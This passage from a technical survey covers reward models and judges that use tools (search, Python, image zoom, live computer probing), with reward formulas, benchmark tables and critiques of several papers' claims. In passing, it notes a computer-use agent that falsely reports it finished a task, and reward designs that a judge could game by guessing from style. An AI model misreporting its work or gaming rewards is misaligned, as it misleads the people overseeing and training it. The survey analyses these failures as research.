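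The advantage nearly disappears on other kinds of pairs. On two older benchmarks, PandaLM and RewardBench, OpenReward averaged 78.5 percent and RRM-7B, a judge without tools, averaged 78.1. However, OpenReward needed far less training data, 27,000 examples compared with 420,000 for RRM-7B.

A reward model's search may have little to do with its verdict. In one published run, the question was how foreign influences shaped Romania's culture. RM-R1 preferred the answer with a numbered list. OpenReward searched Wikipedia, found material on Slavic influences that agreed with the other answer, and correctly chose that one. But its main stated reason was that the answer was more detailed and specific, which it could have determined without searching.

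### Writing code to test an answer

TIR-Judge uses a Python interpreter instead of a search engine. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to alternate between reasoning, writing code and reading the output, running code at most three times per verdict. It can score a single answer, compare two, or pick the best of several.

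In one TIR-Judge example, a user wants a letter to a friend written entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. Qwen3-8B, judging without tools, counted 23 in answer A and 20 in answer B, but chose B as having more. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python, which counted 58 in A and 60 in B and found lowercase letters in B, and it correctly chose A. The code supplied the missing computation, since the text already contained all the information needed for the verdict.

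The training reward is

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 · [R_t = 1 and R_f = 1])

where R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and the square brackets equal 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. R_t is 1 if the code ran without errors and within the limit of three calls. R_f is 1 if the output followed the required format. A correct verdict that follows a crashed script therefore earns 0.1 instead of 1. On questions about safety and general helpfulness, using code at all reduces the reward to 0.1, because Xu and colleagues wanted the judge to learn where code is unnecessary. During training they also excluded the interpreter's output from the text that the model learns to predict, so that it would not memorize results.

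The researchers prepare the model for this training in two ways. TIR-Judge-Distill first imitates about 10,000 successful runs by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. TIR-Judge-Zero, which has no teacher model, goes through a round of reinforcement learning and then generates four runs for each question. The researchers keep one run per question that is correct and free of errors, preferring short runs with few tool calls. They then train the original model on these runs and begin another round of reinforcement learning.

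The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of versions of Qwen3-8B at choosing between two answers. PPE Correctness contains pairs of correct and incorrect answers to questions in mathematics, science, programming and instruction following.

| Version | PPE Correctness | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, no judge training | 65.5 | 61.3 |
| Tool, no judge training | 65.7 | 52.5 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 73.0 | 74.3 |
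| TIR-Judge-Zero | 75.7 | 68.9 |

Giving an untrained model a code interpreter did not help it on the first benchmark and lowered its score by almost nine points on the second. When the model scored answers one at a time, adding the interpreter reduced its accuracy on IFBench from 55.9 to 27.1 percent. Syntax and formatting errors together affected only about 6 percent of cases in the error analysis, so the main cause was more likely that the model tested the wrong thing or drew the wrong conclusion from the output.

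The trained versions also had practice at judging, so these numbers don't measure how much of the later gain came from the tool. Xu and colleagues therefore trained another judge on the same data with code execution turned off. The judge with code did better on reasoning and instruction following but slightly worse on chat and safety.

Running code did not make up for a judge's missing knowledge. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of several answers, the 8B TIR-Judge-Zero scored higher than Claude Opus 4 in mathematics (84.1 versus 74.9 percent) but lower on factual questions (64.8 versus 82.7 percent). A Python interpreter without internet access can't look up who signed a treaty, and a model with 8 billion parameters can store fewer such facts than a large one.

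### Checking a solution forward and backward

*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with 4 billion parameters to check each solution to a mathematics problem in two separate runs. In the forward run, the model starts from the problem and tests whether each step follows from the ones before it. In the backward run, it starts from the final answer and works out what would have to be true for that answer to be correct. In each run, the model first lists the points to verify, then checks them with up to three Python calls, and ends with "true" or "false".

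One solution they checked concerns this problem: the product of 3t² + 5t + a and 4t² + bt − 2 is 12t⁴ + 26t³ − 8t² − 16t + 6, so what is a + b? The solution finds a = −3 and b = 11/2 and answers 5/2. The backward run lists what the answer depends on, namely the expansion of the product, the equations derived from it, and the values of a and b. It expands the product in Python and finds that the coefficient of t² is 4a + 5b − 6, where the solution has 4a + 5b − 10. Then it puts b = 11/2 into the equation for t³, which requires 3b + 20 = 26, and gets 36.5. It rejects the solution. (The correct values are a = −3 and b = 2, so the answer is −1.)

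A forward check would also expand the product again. Substituting the final values into the original problem differs more from a forward check, because it can expose a wrong answer without locating the step that caused it.

For best-of-N selection, a solution's score is the average probability that the two runs assign to "true". When the system is used to request corrections, it accepts a solution only if both runs approve it. Suppose each run accepts 90 percent of correct solutions and 30 percent of wrong ones. If their errors were independent, the system would accept 81 percent of correct solutions and 9 percent of wrong ones. The actual benefit is probably smaller, because the same model does both runs.

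Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate 15,000 checking runs that had ended in the right verdict. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each run with 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, with no separate reward for using tools.

The AgentV-RL paper tests best-of-N selection with 128 solutions to each problem, drawn from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each reward model chose from the same solutions, and the table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct. Qwen3-4B is the model AgentV-RL was trained from. The process model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, and the outcome models are Skywork-V2-Llama-8B and INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B.

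| Dataset | N | AgentV-RL, 4B | Qwen3-4B, text only | Process model, 7B | Outcome model, 8B | Outcome model, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 32 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 54.4 | 54.6 |
| MATH500 | 64 | 76.2 | 72.6 | 69.4 | 55.2 | 56.4 |
| MATH500 | 128 | 79.0 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K | 32 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 94.5 | 87.5 | 91.2 |
| GSM8K | 64 | 92.6 | 91.2 | 94.7 | 87.3 | 90.8 |
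| GSM8K | 128 | 93.3 | 92.2 | 95.4 | 87.6 | 91.5 |
| Gaokao2023 | 32 | 54.5 | 52.2 | 50.9 | 41.6 | 40.8 |
| Gaokao2023 | 64 | 55.1 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 37.4 | 42.6 |
| Gaokao2023 | 128 | 57.4 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 39.7 | 44.4 |
| AIME24 | 32 | 46.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 30.0 | 40.0 |
| AIME24 | 64 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| AIME24 | 128 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |

The paper's headline result is a 25.2-point lead over a leading outcome model on MATH500 (79.0 versus 53.8). The lead over the text-only Qwen3-4B is 6.6 points. The process model does better on GSM8K's grade-school problems. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 46.7 percent is two problems.

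More importantly, AgentV-RL's accuracy on the three harder sets rises steadily as N grows from 32 to 128 solutions, while the text-only model's accuracy barely moves or falls. AgentV-RL seems to rank wrong solutions at the top less often than the text-only model does.

AgentV-RL achieves most of its gain on MATH500 without Python. At N = 128, the text-only model scores 72.4 percent, AgentV-RL without tools 77.4, and the full system 79.0. On Gaokao2023, a set of problems from Chinese university entrance exams, the scores are 51.9, 55.1 and 57.4, in the same order. The two-way procedure generates more than three times as many tokens per solution as the text-only model, so part of its gain may come from more reasoning.

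Zhang and colleagues also used the judges' criticism to correct solutions. On Gaokao2023, one round of criticism from AgentV-RL raised the policy's accuracy from about 37 to 75.6 percent, and criticism from the text-only Qwen3-4B raised it to 64.9 percent. These gains reflect more than the quality of the judgments, because a critique can reveal part of the correct solution.

In a smaller test outside mathematics, the model could search the web while judging answers to 150 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. It was right 66 percent of the time. Without search, Qwen3-4B was right 40 percent of the time, and Mistral Small, which is six times as large, was right 63 percent of the time.

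### What the design choices gain and lose

Fixed checks are easy to study and repair. Peng and colleagues found the problem with RewardAgent's router by replacing one part of the system at a time and measuring the effect. But the router chooses the checks without using either answer, and the factual check looks for only one main disagreement between the answers. If both answers give the same wrong date, the check misses the error.

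OpenReward and TIR-Judge can use one result to choose the next check, but the model can choose badly. It may stop before it gets to the decisive claim or test something irrelevant, and results for untrained Qwen models show that this can make a judge worse than it was without tools. You et al. note that one judge can combine several kinds of control. AgentV-RL, for example, fixes the stages in advance, writes a plan for each solution, and decides during the check when to run code or stop.

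When a formula combines the evidence, anyone can see why an answer won. In the Everest example, the facts contributed 1 point and the style 0.2. However, if a search returns a page about the wrong mountain, the formula still adds the resulting score at full weight. A model that reads the evidence before giving its verdict can ignore such a page, but it can also ignore a good one, as the judges did in the experiments with altered reference answers. Its written explanation doesn't prove which evidence decided the verdict.

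AgentV-RL uses one model for the forward run and another for the backward run, and averages the probabilities they assign to "true". If the forward run assigns 0.9 and the backward run finds an error and assigns 0.2, the average is 0.55. That solution ranks above one that gets 0.5 from both runs, although a rule requiring both runs to approve would reject the first solution.

The training rewards differ most when a judge gets the verdict right but uses its tools badly or not at all.

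| Result of a run | OpenReward | TIR-Judge | AgentV-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, tool used well | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Right verdict, no tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right verdict, unsuitable tool or broken code | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The TIR-Judge column applies to tasks where code is allowed and the format is correct. TIR-Judge's reward discourages careless code without pushing the judge to run unnecessary code. OpenReward's bonus does push the judge to search, and Hu and colleagues found that their judge stopped searching without it. AgentV-RL has no such bonus and still makes 1.6 Python calls per solution on average. It may keep using code because it first learned from examples that used tools, or because code is more obviously useful in mathematics than search is in comparing two essays.

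Rewarding only the verdict lets the judge develop its own way of checking, but it may learn to guess from style instead. Rewarding tool use prevents this but may teach the judge to run unnecessary searches. None of the three rewards tests whether the evidence supports the verdict, so a judge that misreads the right page and picks the right answer by chance still receives the full reward.

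## How a reward model inspects images, documents and running software

A judge can inspect an image by zooming in, or a document by turning to the right page. To grade a computer-use agent, it may have to open a file or check a setting on the machine. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists files, databases, application memory and network state among the things a screenshot may not show.

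### ARM-Thinker's loop and tools

Ding and colleagues released ARM-Thinker in December 2025 and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, as a judge that can use tools. The model repeatedly writes a thought, calls a tool and reads the result, until it gives a verdict instead of calling a tool. In the earlier notation for active judges, the tool call is the action a_t and the result is the observation o_t. The software names every candidate answer and image, so the model can return to a crop it made two turns ago.

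The image tool crops and enlarges a region, which the model specifies as a box with coordinates from 0 to 1,000 on each axis. In a photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, a box from 400 to 500 on both axes covers 400 by 300 pixels. If the model first received the photograph shrunk to a width of 1,000 pixels, that region was only 100 pixels wide, so the crop can show details that the shrunken copy lost.

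The judge has two document tools. One takes a query, finds up to five matching pages and returns them side by side in a single image. The other returns a page by its number. Ding and colleagues limit the long side of each page to 1,120 pixels, and the software shrinks the combined image further if it is too large. The judge can therefore search for a likely page, then open it alone to read it in more detail.

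The text tools are 19 small programs that check whether an answer meets constraints such as a word limit, a required keyword or a fixed number of decimal places. Each returns true or false.

The image and document tools can give the judge evidence it lacks, while the text tools only add computation. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Agentic Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues) describes a related reward agent, Argos, which chooses scoring functions for each sample to check the answer, the locations of the objects it mentions, and the reasoning.

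### The zip code on page 5

In the complaint-form case above, a user asks what zip code to send the form to. One answer gives 89104 and the other 89706. Qwen2.5-VL-7B describes a "Mail to" section containing an address on East Sahara Avenue in Las Vegas with the zip code 89104, and chooses the first answer.

The answers give different zip codes, so ARM-Thinker calls the search tool with a query about the zip code. The tool returns pages 7, 5, 10, 14 and 13, in that order. On page 5, ARM-Thinker finds a mailing address in Carson City, Nevada, with the zip code 89706, and it correctly chooses the second answer.

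The static judge may also have had page 5. ARM-Thinker's prompt describes the document as one combined image with its pages in rows, so a judge without tools probably sees each page at a small size. It can misread the page or choose another plausible address, and it can't look again. But if the search tool had not returned page 5 among its five results, ARM-Thinker would have needed a better query or a lucky guess at the page number.

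### Making pairs with a known winner

To train a judge, Ding and colleagues needed pairs of answers with a known winner. For general questions about images, they took about 40,000 examples from an existing collection of preferences, and used both orders of the two answers so that position would not give away the winner. For tasks that call for tools, they started from collections that had only a question q, an image I and a correct answer r⁺. GPT-4o mini wrote a related answer r⁻ with a mistake in it, which gave them

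(q, I, r⁺, r⁻), where r⁺ is the better answer

They discarded pairs whose answers were too similar. They also discarded examples that the base model judged correctly five times out of five, since it had little left to learn from them.

The correct answers in this method came from the original collections and the wrong ones from GPT-4o mini, so a judge could learn to recognize GPT-4o mini's style instead of checking the image. Reward models trained on the POVID collection similarly learned to reject irrelevant description.

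Stronger vision-language models then used the tools to judge the remaining examples. Ding and colleagues kept the runs that had the right format, reached the right verdict and called a tool successfully, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate those runs. About 6,000 of the examples in this stage came from the three kinds of tool task. Because this stage trained the model on examples of tool use, Ding and colleagues' statement that ARM-Thinker learned to call tools "without explicit tool-use supervision" applies only to the reinforcement learning that followed.

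### Two stages of reward

Reinforcement learning used about 20,000 examples for the zoom tool and 4,000 for the document tools. It had two stages with different rewards. In the first stage, the reward is

R = R_f + R_try · [the run calls at least one tool]

where R_f is for following the required format and R_try is for trying a tool. The verdict doesn't matter at this point. In the second stage, the reward depends on the verdict:

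```
R = R_f + R_try          wrong verdict, at least one tool call
R = R_f + R_a            right verdict, no successful tool call
R = R_f + R_a + R_succ   right verdict, at least one successful tool call
```

Here R_a is the reward for a correct verdict and R_succ is the reward for a tool call that worked. The table shows both stages with invented values of 0.2 each for R_f and R_try, 1 for R_a and 0.5 for R_succ. The formula doesn't cover a wrong verdict without a tool call, which presumably earns only R_f.

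| Run | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, successful tool call | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Right verdict, tool call that failed | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Right verdict, no tool call | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong verdict, tool call | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong verdict, no tool call | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ding and colleagues describe R_succ as credit for a tool that contributed directly to a correct prediction, but the formula doesn't check whether the tool contributed. If the judge crops an empty patch of sky and then guesses correctly, it still receives the full 1.7. The reward also gives a little credit for tool calls that precede a wrong verdict. OpenReward's developers found that rewarding such calls made their judge search too much.

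Ding and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. When they rewarded only accuracy and format, the judge made about 0.7 tool calls per example and reached 77.5 percent accuracy. When they added a constant bonus for calling a tool, it made about 1.15 calls and reached 78.5 percent. Their own design reached the highest accuracy on the plotted curves, with about 1.12 calls. They conclude that a constant bonus causes overuse, but 1.12 and 1.15 are nearly the same rate. The comparison better supports the claim that a judge needs some incentive to use tools, although accuracy was only one point higher with the constant bonus than without it.

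### ARMBench-VL

Existing benchmarks did not give judges any tools, so Ding and colleagues built one that does. ARMBench-VL has 1,499 items in three tracks, which match ARM-Thinker's three groups of tools. In the track on fine details, one item asks which animals the four yellow patterns on a dark red box show. One answer is fish and the other is crabs, and both cite the conventions of seafood packaging as evidence. For this track and the one on long documents, a single large model wrote the right and wrong answers in similar styles and lengths, so the wording gives fewer clues about which is right. In the instruction track, the judge decides whether a single answer satisfies a constraint, such as telling a story in 120 to 150 words.

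The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Track | Items | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine details in images | 550 | 51.8 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| Long documents | 460 | 41.1 | 52.4 | 58.7 |
| Following instructions | 489 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 69.5 |
| Average of the tracks | 1,499 | 46.1 | 64.6 | 63.3 |

Although 92 items offer four answers, most have two possible verdicts, so guessing would score about 50 percent on those. Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore does no better than chance, and ARM-Thinker barely beats chance on long documents, the track that the zip-code case illustrates. In these results, the largest gain by far is in following instructions, at 28.4 points, compared with 15.8 for fine details and 11.3 for long documents, although Ding and colleagues write that the largest gains appear on long documents and fine details.

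In the ARM-Thinker paper's results, GPT-4o averages 64.9 and ARM-Thinker 64.0 across ARMBench-VL, VL-RewardBench and the text-only RewardBench 2. The paper nevertheless states that ARM-Thinker surpasses GPT-4o on average. That is true of ARMBench-VL, which the same team designed around ARM-Thinker's tools. Coming so close to GPT-4o overall is still a good result for a 7-billion-parameter judge.

### How much of the gain comes from the tools

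Ding and colleagues tested both the base model and ARM-Thinker with and without the tools. They used ARMBench-VL and three other tests, in which the model answers questions about small details in large images instead of judging answers.

| Model | Tools | ARMBench-VL | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Off | 46.1 | 75.4 | 69.1 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | On | 44.3 | 50.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
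| ARM-Thinker | Off | 59.2 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 70.5 |
| ARM-Thinker | On | 64.6 | 86.4 | 80.1 | 73.7 |

Tools lowered the untrained model's score on every test, by 25 points on V*. TIR-Judge also reports that an untrained model got worse when it was given a Python interpreter. A model that crops the wrong region no longer sees the rest of the image and may treat the crop as the whole image.

ARM-Thinker scores 64.6 percent on ARMBench-VL, compared with 46.1 percent for its base model. With its tools switched off, it still scores 59.2 percent, so only 5.4 of the 18.5 points gained, or 29 percent, depend on having the tools at the time of judgment. Most of what it learned was therefore how to judge rather than how to gather evidence. Ding and colleagues call ARM-Thinker without tools "comparable to" the base model, but it scores 13.1 points higher.

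Even the 5.4 points may overstate what the tools contribute. ARM-Thinker was trained with the tools, so it had little training in judging without them. A judge trained on the same pairs without tools might score higher than 59.2. On the other hand, training with the zoom tool may have taught the model where to look in an image, which would help it even without the tool.

### From the recorded run to the live machine

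After an agent operates a computer, a judge can inspect the log and, if nobody has reset it, the machine itself. Inspecting the log takes less work than operating the machine, so it makes sense to start there, as VAGEN does. *Agentic Reward Modeling* introduced VAGEN in February 2026. Its judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, with tools to open any screenshot from the run, execute shell commands and Python code, and operate the computer with mouse and keyboard.

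Before the judge starts, another language model shortens the log. It keeps what appeared on the screen at each step and what the agent did, and removes the agent's plans and interpretations. For example, when an agent wrote that it would install Spotify through Snap because this is the easiest way on Ubuntu, the summary included only the notification on the desktop and the agent's opening of a terminal. This reduces the influence of the agent's account, which the judges tested in OSReward relied on heavily.

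The judge then escalates in three stages and stops as soon as it has clear evidence:

```
1. Read the task, the summary and the last screenshot.
   If they settle the matter, give the verdict.
2. Open earlier screenshots, one at a time.
   If they settle the matter, give the verdict.
3. Probe the live machine: shell or Python first,
   then mouse and keyboard. Give the verdict.
```

The verdict is success or failure, with low, medium or high confidence. Only the third stage can reveal something that the log doesn't contain.

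On Android phones, where the agent has no command line, the judge can only look at screenshots and operate the phone.

### A last screen that fits both outcomes

VAGEN's published cases include the Do Not Disturb task mentioned at the beginning. At step 3, the agent has opened a panel that contains the switch. It tries to click the switch, but at step 4 the panel is gone and the screen shows an ordinary desktop. At step 5, the agent says it has turned on Do Not Disturb.

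The switch is still off, but the last screen looks right because a successful run would also end on the desktop with the panel closed. Perhaps the panel closed by itself before the click, or the agent clicked in the wrong place.

VAGEN's judge opens the screenshots from steps 3 and 4. They show the Do Not Disturb switch in the off position and then the empty desktop. This doesn't establish whether the setting is now on, so the judge takes a fresh screenshot of the live machine. It shows a notification about software updates, which should not appear if Do Not Disturb is on. To find the switch, the judge clicks in the top right corner and opens the power menu by mistake. It closes the menu, clicks on the clock, and finds the switch gray and inactive. It then runs several shell commands to confirm the setting and fails the run with high confidence.

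The notification was useful evidence but not proof, since it might have appeared before the agent's click. The switch itself was conclusive. The judge needed ten steps to check a task that took the agent five.

VAGEN argues that verification is usually easier than the task, which is probably true for many tasks. An agent that buys a book has to search, order and pay, while a judge only has to open the order page. Part of the paper's evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9 percent of tasks as the agent and gave the correct verdict on 83.1 percent of runs as the judge. These figures aren't comparable, because a judge that accepted every run would be right 55.9 percent of the time. The step counts are more convincing, with the agent averaging 28.5 steps over all tasks and the judge 17.4.

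### VAGEN against judges that only read the log

The evaluation of VAGEN used 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B attempted the tasks, and UI-TARS completed 22.4 percent of them. The evaluation compared VAGEN with seven other ways of judging, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, so the differences in accuracy come from the judging procedure. The table gives accuracy in percent against labels that people had corrected.

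| Judging method | What the judge uses | Claude's runs | UI-TARS's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | Last screenshot | 73.8 | 79.8 |
| WebRL | Last screenshot, all actions | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots, no text | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots, all actions | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| ProRe | Mostly live probing | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| VAGEN | The log, then live probing if needed | 92.9 | 93.4 |

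ProRe also probes the live machine, using one model to plan the probes and another to carry them out. According to the VAGEN paper, the planner can request checks that make no sense because it has no direct access to the log or the machine.

The benchmark uses a script for each task to check whether the agent succeeded, and these scripts are often too strict. One agent, asked to change Chrome's language to Korean, did so with shell commands instead of the menus, and the script failed it. Two annotators therefore rechecked the runs that the scripts had failed, and agreed that 34 of Claude's had succeeded. An audit of the runs that the scripts had passed found no errors. The correction raised VAGEN's accuracy on Claude's runs from 83.1 to 92.9 percent, a larger gain than for any other method in the table, so VAGEN must have accepted nearly all of the relabeled runs before the annotators did.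 The developers do not report whether the annotators knew VAGEN's verdicts.

Most of UI-TARS's runs failed, so a judge could reach high accuracy on them just by rejecting every one. Measured against the scripts' labels, such a judge would be right 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 77.8 percent for FullTrajEval and 85.0 percent for VAGEN.

To measure the value of live probing, the developers removed tools from VAGEN and used the scripts' labels. The table shows accuracy in percent and, for Claude's runs, how many steps the judge took and screenshots it used.

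| Version of VAGEN | Claude's runs | UI-TARS's runs | Steps | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 83.1 | 85.0 | 17.4 | 11.9 |
| No live tools | 78.5 | 79.2 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| No mouse and keyboard | 79.4 | 80.9 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| No shell or Python | 82.0 | 84.5 | 19.7 | 18.7 |
| No access to earlier screenshots | 80.5 | 82.2 | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| No fixed order of escalation | 80.8 | 82.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 |
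| Unshortened log | 82.8 | 82.8 | 17.7 | 12.2 |

Live tools add 4.6 points when the judge evaluates Claude's runs and 5.8 when it evaluates UI-TARS's. This comparison isolates the effect of tools better than the one for ARM-Thinker, because this judge wasn't trained to depend on them, although its instructions mention them. Most of the benefit comes from using the mouse and keyboard, so shell commands alone rarely reach the decisive evidence. Shell commands mainly save effort, because the judge needs over 50% more screenshots without them.

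Even when the judge can inspect the machine, it takes more steps and makes more mistakes if it can't see the earlier screenshots in the log. Telling the judge to escalate in a fixed order adds 2.3 points on Claude's runs and 2.5 on UI-TARS's, although the judge could have chosen that order itself.

Shortening the log barely mattered for Claude's runs but added 2.2 points on UI-TARS's. Similarly, in the comparison of ZeroGUI and FullTrajEval, adding the agent's text to the screenshots made the judge slightly more accurate on Claude's runs and slightly less accurate on UI-TARS's. A weak agent's account apparently contains more false claims.

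### A judge that delegates its checks

VAGEN relies on prompting a capable general model, which would be expensive to run on every attempt in a large training program. *VeriCUA*, from October 2026, describes a cheaper arrangement that divides the work between two models. A small judge with 1 to 4 billion parameters decides what to check and when to stop, and a separate model called the Probe operates the computer and collects the evidence.

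The judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, and writes three to five conditions for success. For a request to change a document's title and save the file, it might write that the file is open, that the title has the exact wording, and that the change is saved. It marks each condition as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The overall verdict follows from the marks:

```
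any condition violated      → failure
all conditions satisfied    → success
otherwise                   → uncertain
```

If the verdict is uncertain, the judge sends only the unresolved conditions to the Probe, which has up to 15 steps on the live machine. The Probe returns an updated mark for each condition it could check, with a screenshot as evidence, and the judge decides again. The judge can call the Probe at most twice. The judge never receives the full record of the Probe's actions. This keeps its context short, but it can't detect that the Probe looked in the wrong place unless the screenshot shows this. The judge also has instructions not to treat an agent's label, such as "Done" or "Success", as evidence by itself.

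A judge can avoid most of the work by choosing the right condition to check. In one task, an agent had to insert a user's notes into every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4, as the judge, asked the Probe to compare every slide with its notes, and the Probe kept scrolling without reaching a conclusion. The trained judge asked the Probe to look for a slide without notes. One such slide is enough to prove failure, so the judge stopped there.

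### Learning when to probe

The developers first trained the judge to imitate about 1,270 examples by a larger model, Kimi K2.6, whose verdicts agreed with the benchmark's own evaluation programs. They then used reinforcement learning on 280 OSWorld tasks, with the same kind of program providing the correct verdict. The reward was:

| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.0 | +0.7 |
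| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Still uncertain, or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

This schedule implies a rule for when to probe. Suppose the judge would be right with probability p if it decided now and with probability q after using the Probe, and always reaches a verdict. Its expected rewards are

decide now: p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7

probe first: 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3

With p = 0.7, deciding now is worth 0.49, so the judge should probe if that raises its accuracy above 0.79. With p = 0.9, deciding now is worth 0.83, more than the 0.7 a perfect probe would give. The judge should never probe when p is above about 0.82. When p is below about 0.57, probing is better even if it reveals nothing, because a wrong verdict is penalized less after a probe. These thresholds would change if a developer changed the values in the table.

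The judge has only one chance to learn from each run. OpenReward's developers could sample five verdicts on the same pair of answers and compare them, because reading a pair doesn't change it. A probe may change the machine, for example by closing a dialog with unsaved text, and repeating the agent's actions may not bring back the same state. VeriCUA's training therefore compares each reward with the average over many different runs:

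advantage = (reward − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

This makes the signal noisier, because an easy run gets a high reward regardless of the judge's skill. In a batch with a mean reward of 0.8, a right verdict that needed the Probe gets 0.7, so training slightly discourages it. But a hasty wrong verdict on a similar run gets −0.7, and training discourages it much more. Over many runs, the judge still learns to probe when it needs to.

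### Small trained judges and large untrained ones

The developers tested VeriCUA on 414 OSWorld runs and on 100 runs each from two benchmarks it wasn't trained on, MobileWorld for phones and WebArena-Verified for websites. The judge gave four verdicts on each run, and the developers measured their agreement with the benchmarks' evaluation programs. They used only runs that gave the same outcome in six repetitions, so the results don't cover the unstable states that make training difficult. The table shows percentages, and "untrained" means that a general model acts as the judge in the same arrangement, with the same Probe.

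| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI, 4B, log only | 71.5 | 73.0 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| VAGEN, 4B | 65.3 | 70.3 | 56.3 | 64.0 |
| Untrained, 1B | 52.3 | 58.8 | 40.5 | 50.5 |
| Untrained, 4B | 73.7 | 73.5 | 61.5 | 69.6 |
| Untrained, Kimi K2.6 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 59.0 | 69.6 |
| Untrained, GPT-5.4 | 81.9 | 64.0 | 58.5 | 68.1 |
| VeriCUA, 1B | 77.1 | 75.5 | 62.3 | 71.6 |
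| VeriCUA, 4B | 82.0 | 77.5 | 62.8 | 74.1 |

VAGEN scores far lower here, with a 4-billion-parameter model, than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The runs and labels differ, but the smaller model also has to plan the checks and operate the computer itself. On OSWorld it did worse than ZeroGUI, which reads only the log. Escalating to the live machine helps only if the judge can operate the machine competently.

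The VeriCUA paper's main conclusion is that strategy matters more than scale, because untrained judges from 4 billion parameters up to GPT-5.4 all average between 68 and 70 percent. But their scores are this close only on average. On OSWorld, by far the largest of the three tests, agreement among the untrained judges rises steadily from 52.3 percent for the smallest to 81.9 percent for GPT-5.4, which is about level with the trained 4B judge. GPT-5.4's average is low because it did poorly on 100 phone runs. The evidence does support the narrower claim that training lets a very small judge match a large one. Training raised the 1B judge's average by 21 points and the 4B judge's by 4.5, with a gain of only 1.3 points for the 4B judge on websites.

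The trained 4B judge agreed with the evaluation programs on 74.1 percent of the OSWorld runs without the Probe and 82.0 percent when it could call the Probe twice. Most of the gain came from the first call. Some of the gain may be an artifact, because this judge learned to answer "uncertain" when the log was insufficient, and that answer never matches a program's verdict of success or failure.

Agreement was almost the same with Probes of roughly 35, 9 and 4 billion parameters, at 82.0, 82.7 and 82.1 percent, so carrying out a well-chosen check does not require a large model. Another test used 33 OSWorld runs in which the log omitted the decisive evidence but the Probe could still reach it. When the trained judge wrote the requests, 61.9 percent of the Probe's actions went toward relevant evidence, compared with 47.6 percent when GPT-5.4 wrote them.

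In one of their cases, the Probe found a setting only when it was told where to look. The agent had to disable Presenter Console, a feature of a presentation program, but the log never showed the setting. The trained judge asked the Probe to check it and added that it was under Tools and then Options, where the Probe found it in two steps. When asked only to check the condition, the same Probe took nine steps and never found the setting.

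## Whether checking makes verdicts more accurate

Most results for interactive judges come from developers who tested their own systems, often on their own data. You et al. instead compare published judges on three common benchmarks. They find "no uniform agentic advantage" when comparing five systems they classify as agentic with three judges that reason in text without tools. But one of the scores behind this conclusion is wrong, and the judges differ in much more than their tools.

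### What the three benchmarks contain

In all three benchmarks the judge picks the better of two answers, so guessing scores about 50 percent.

*RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 pairs. Its 1,431 reasoning pairs contain either correct code and buggy code, or a reference solution to a mathematics problem and a model's wrong one. Another 740 concern safety, where the better answer is often a refusal. (*RM-R1* (2025) swaps these two counts, apparently by mistake.) The other 814 are chat pairs, and more than half of them use trick questions or subtly different instructions.

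*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content when the style also varies. It has 529 prompts in mathematics, 441 on safety, 228 in programming and 129 from chat. Each right and each wrong answer comes in a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed formatted version. As *AdaJudge* (2026) explains, the scoring compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons per prompt. A judge that always preferred the more elaborate style would get three right, get three wrong and guess on the three where the styles match, for an average of 50 percent.

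JudgeBench, by Tan et al., has 620 pairs of answers on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Its labels record which answer is objectively correct, not which one people prefer.

### The survey's scores

The table gives accuracy in percent. Multi-Agent Verification prompts several models to each check one aspect of an answer, then adds up their approvals. VerifiAgent checks whether a solution is complete and consistent, then chooses a tool to test it.

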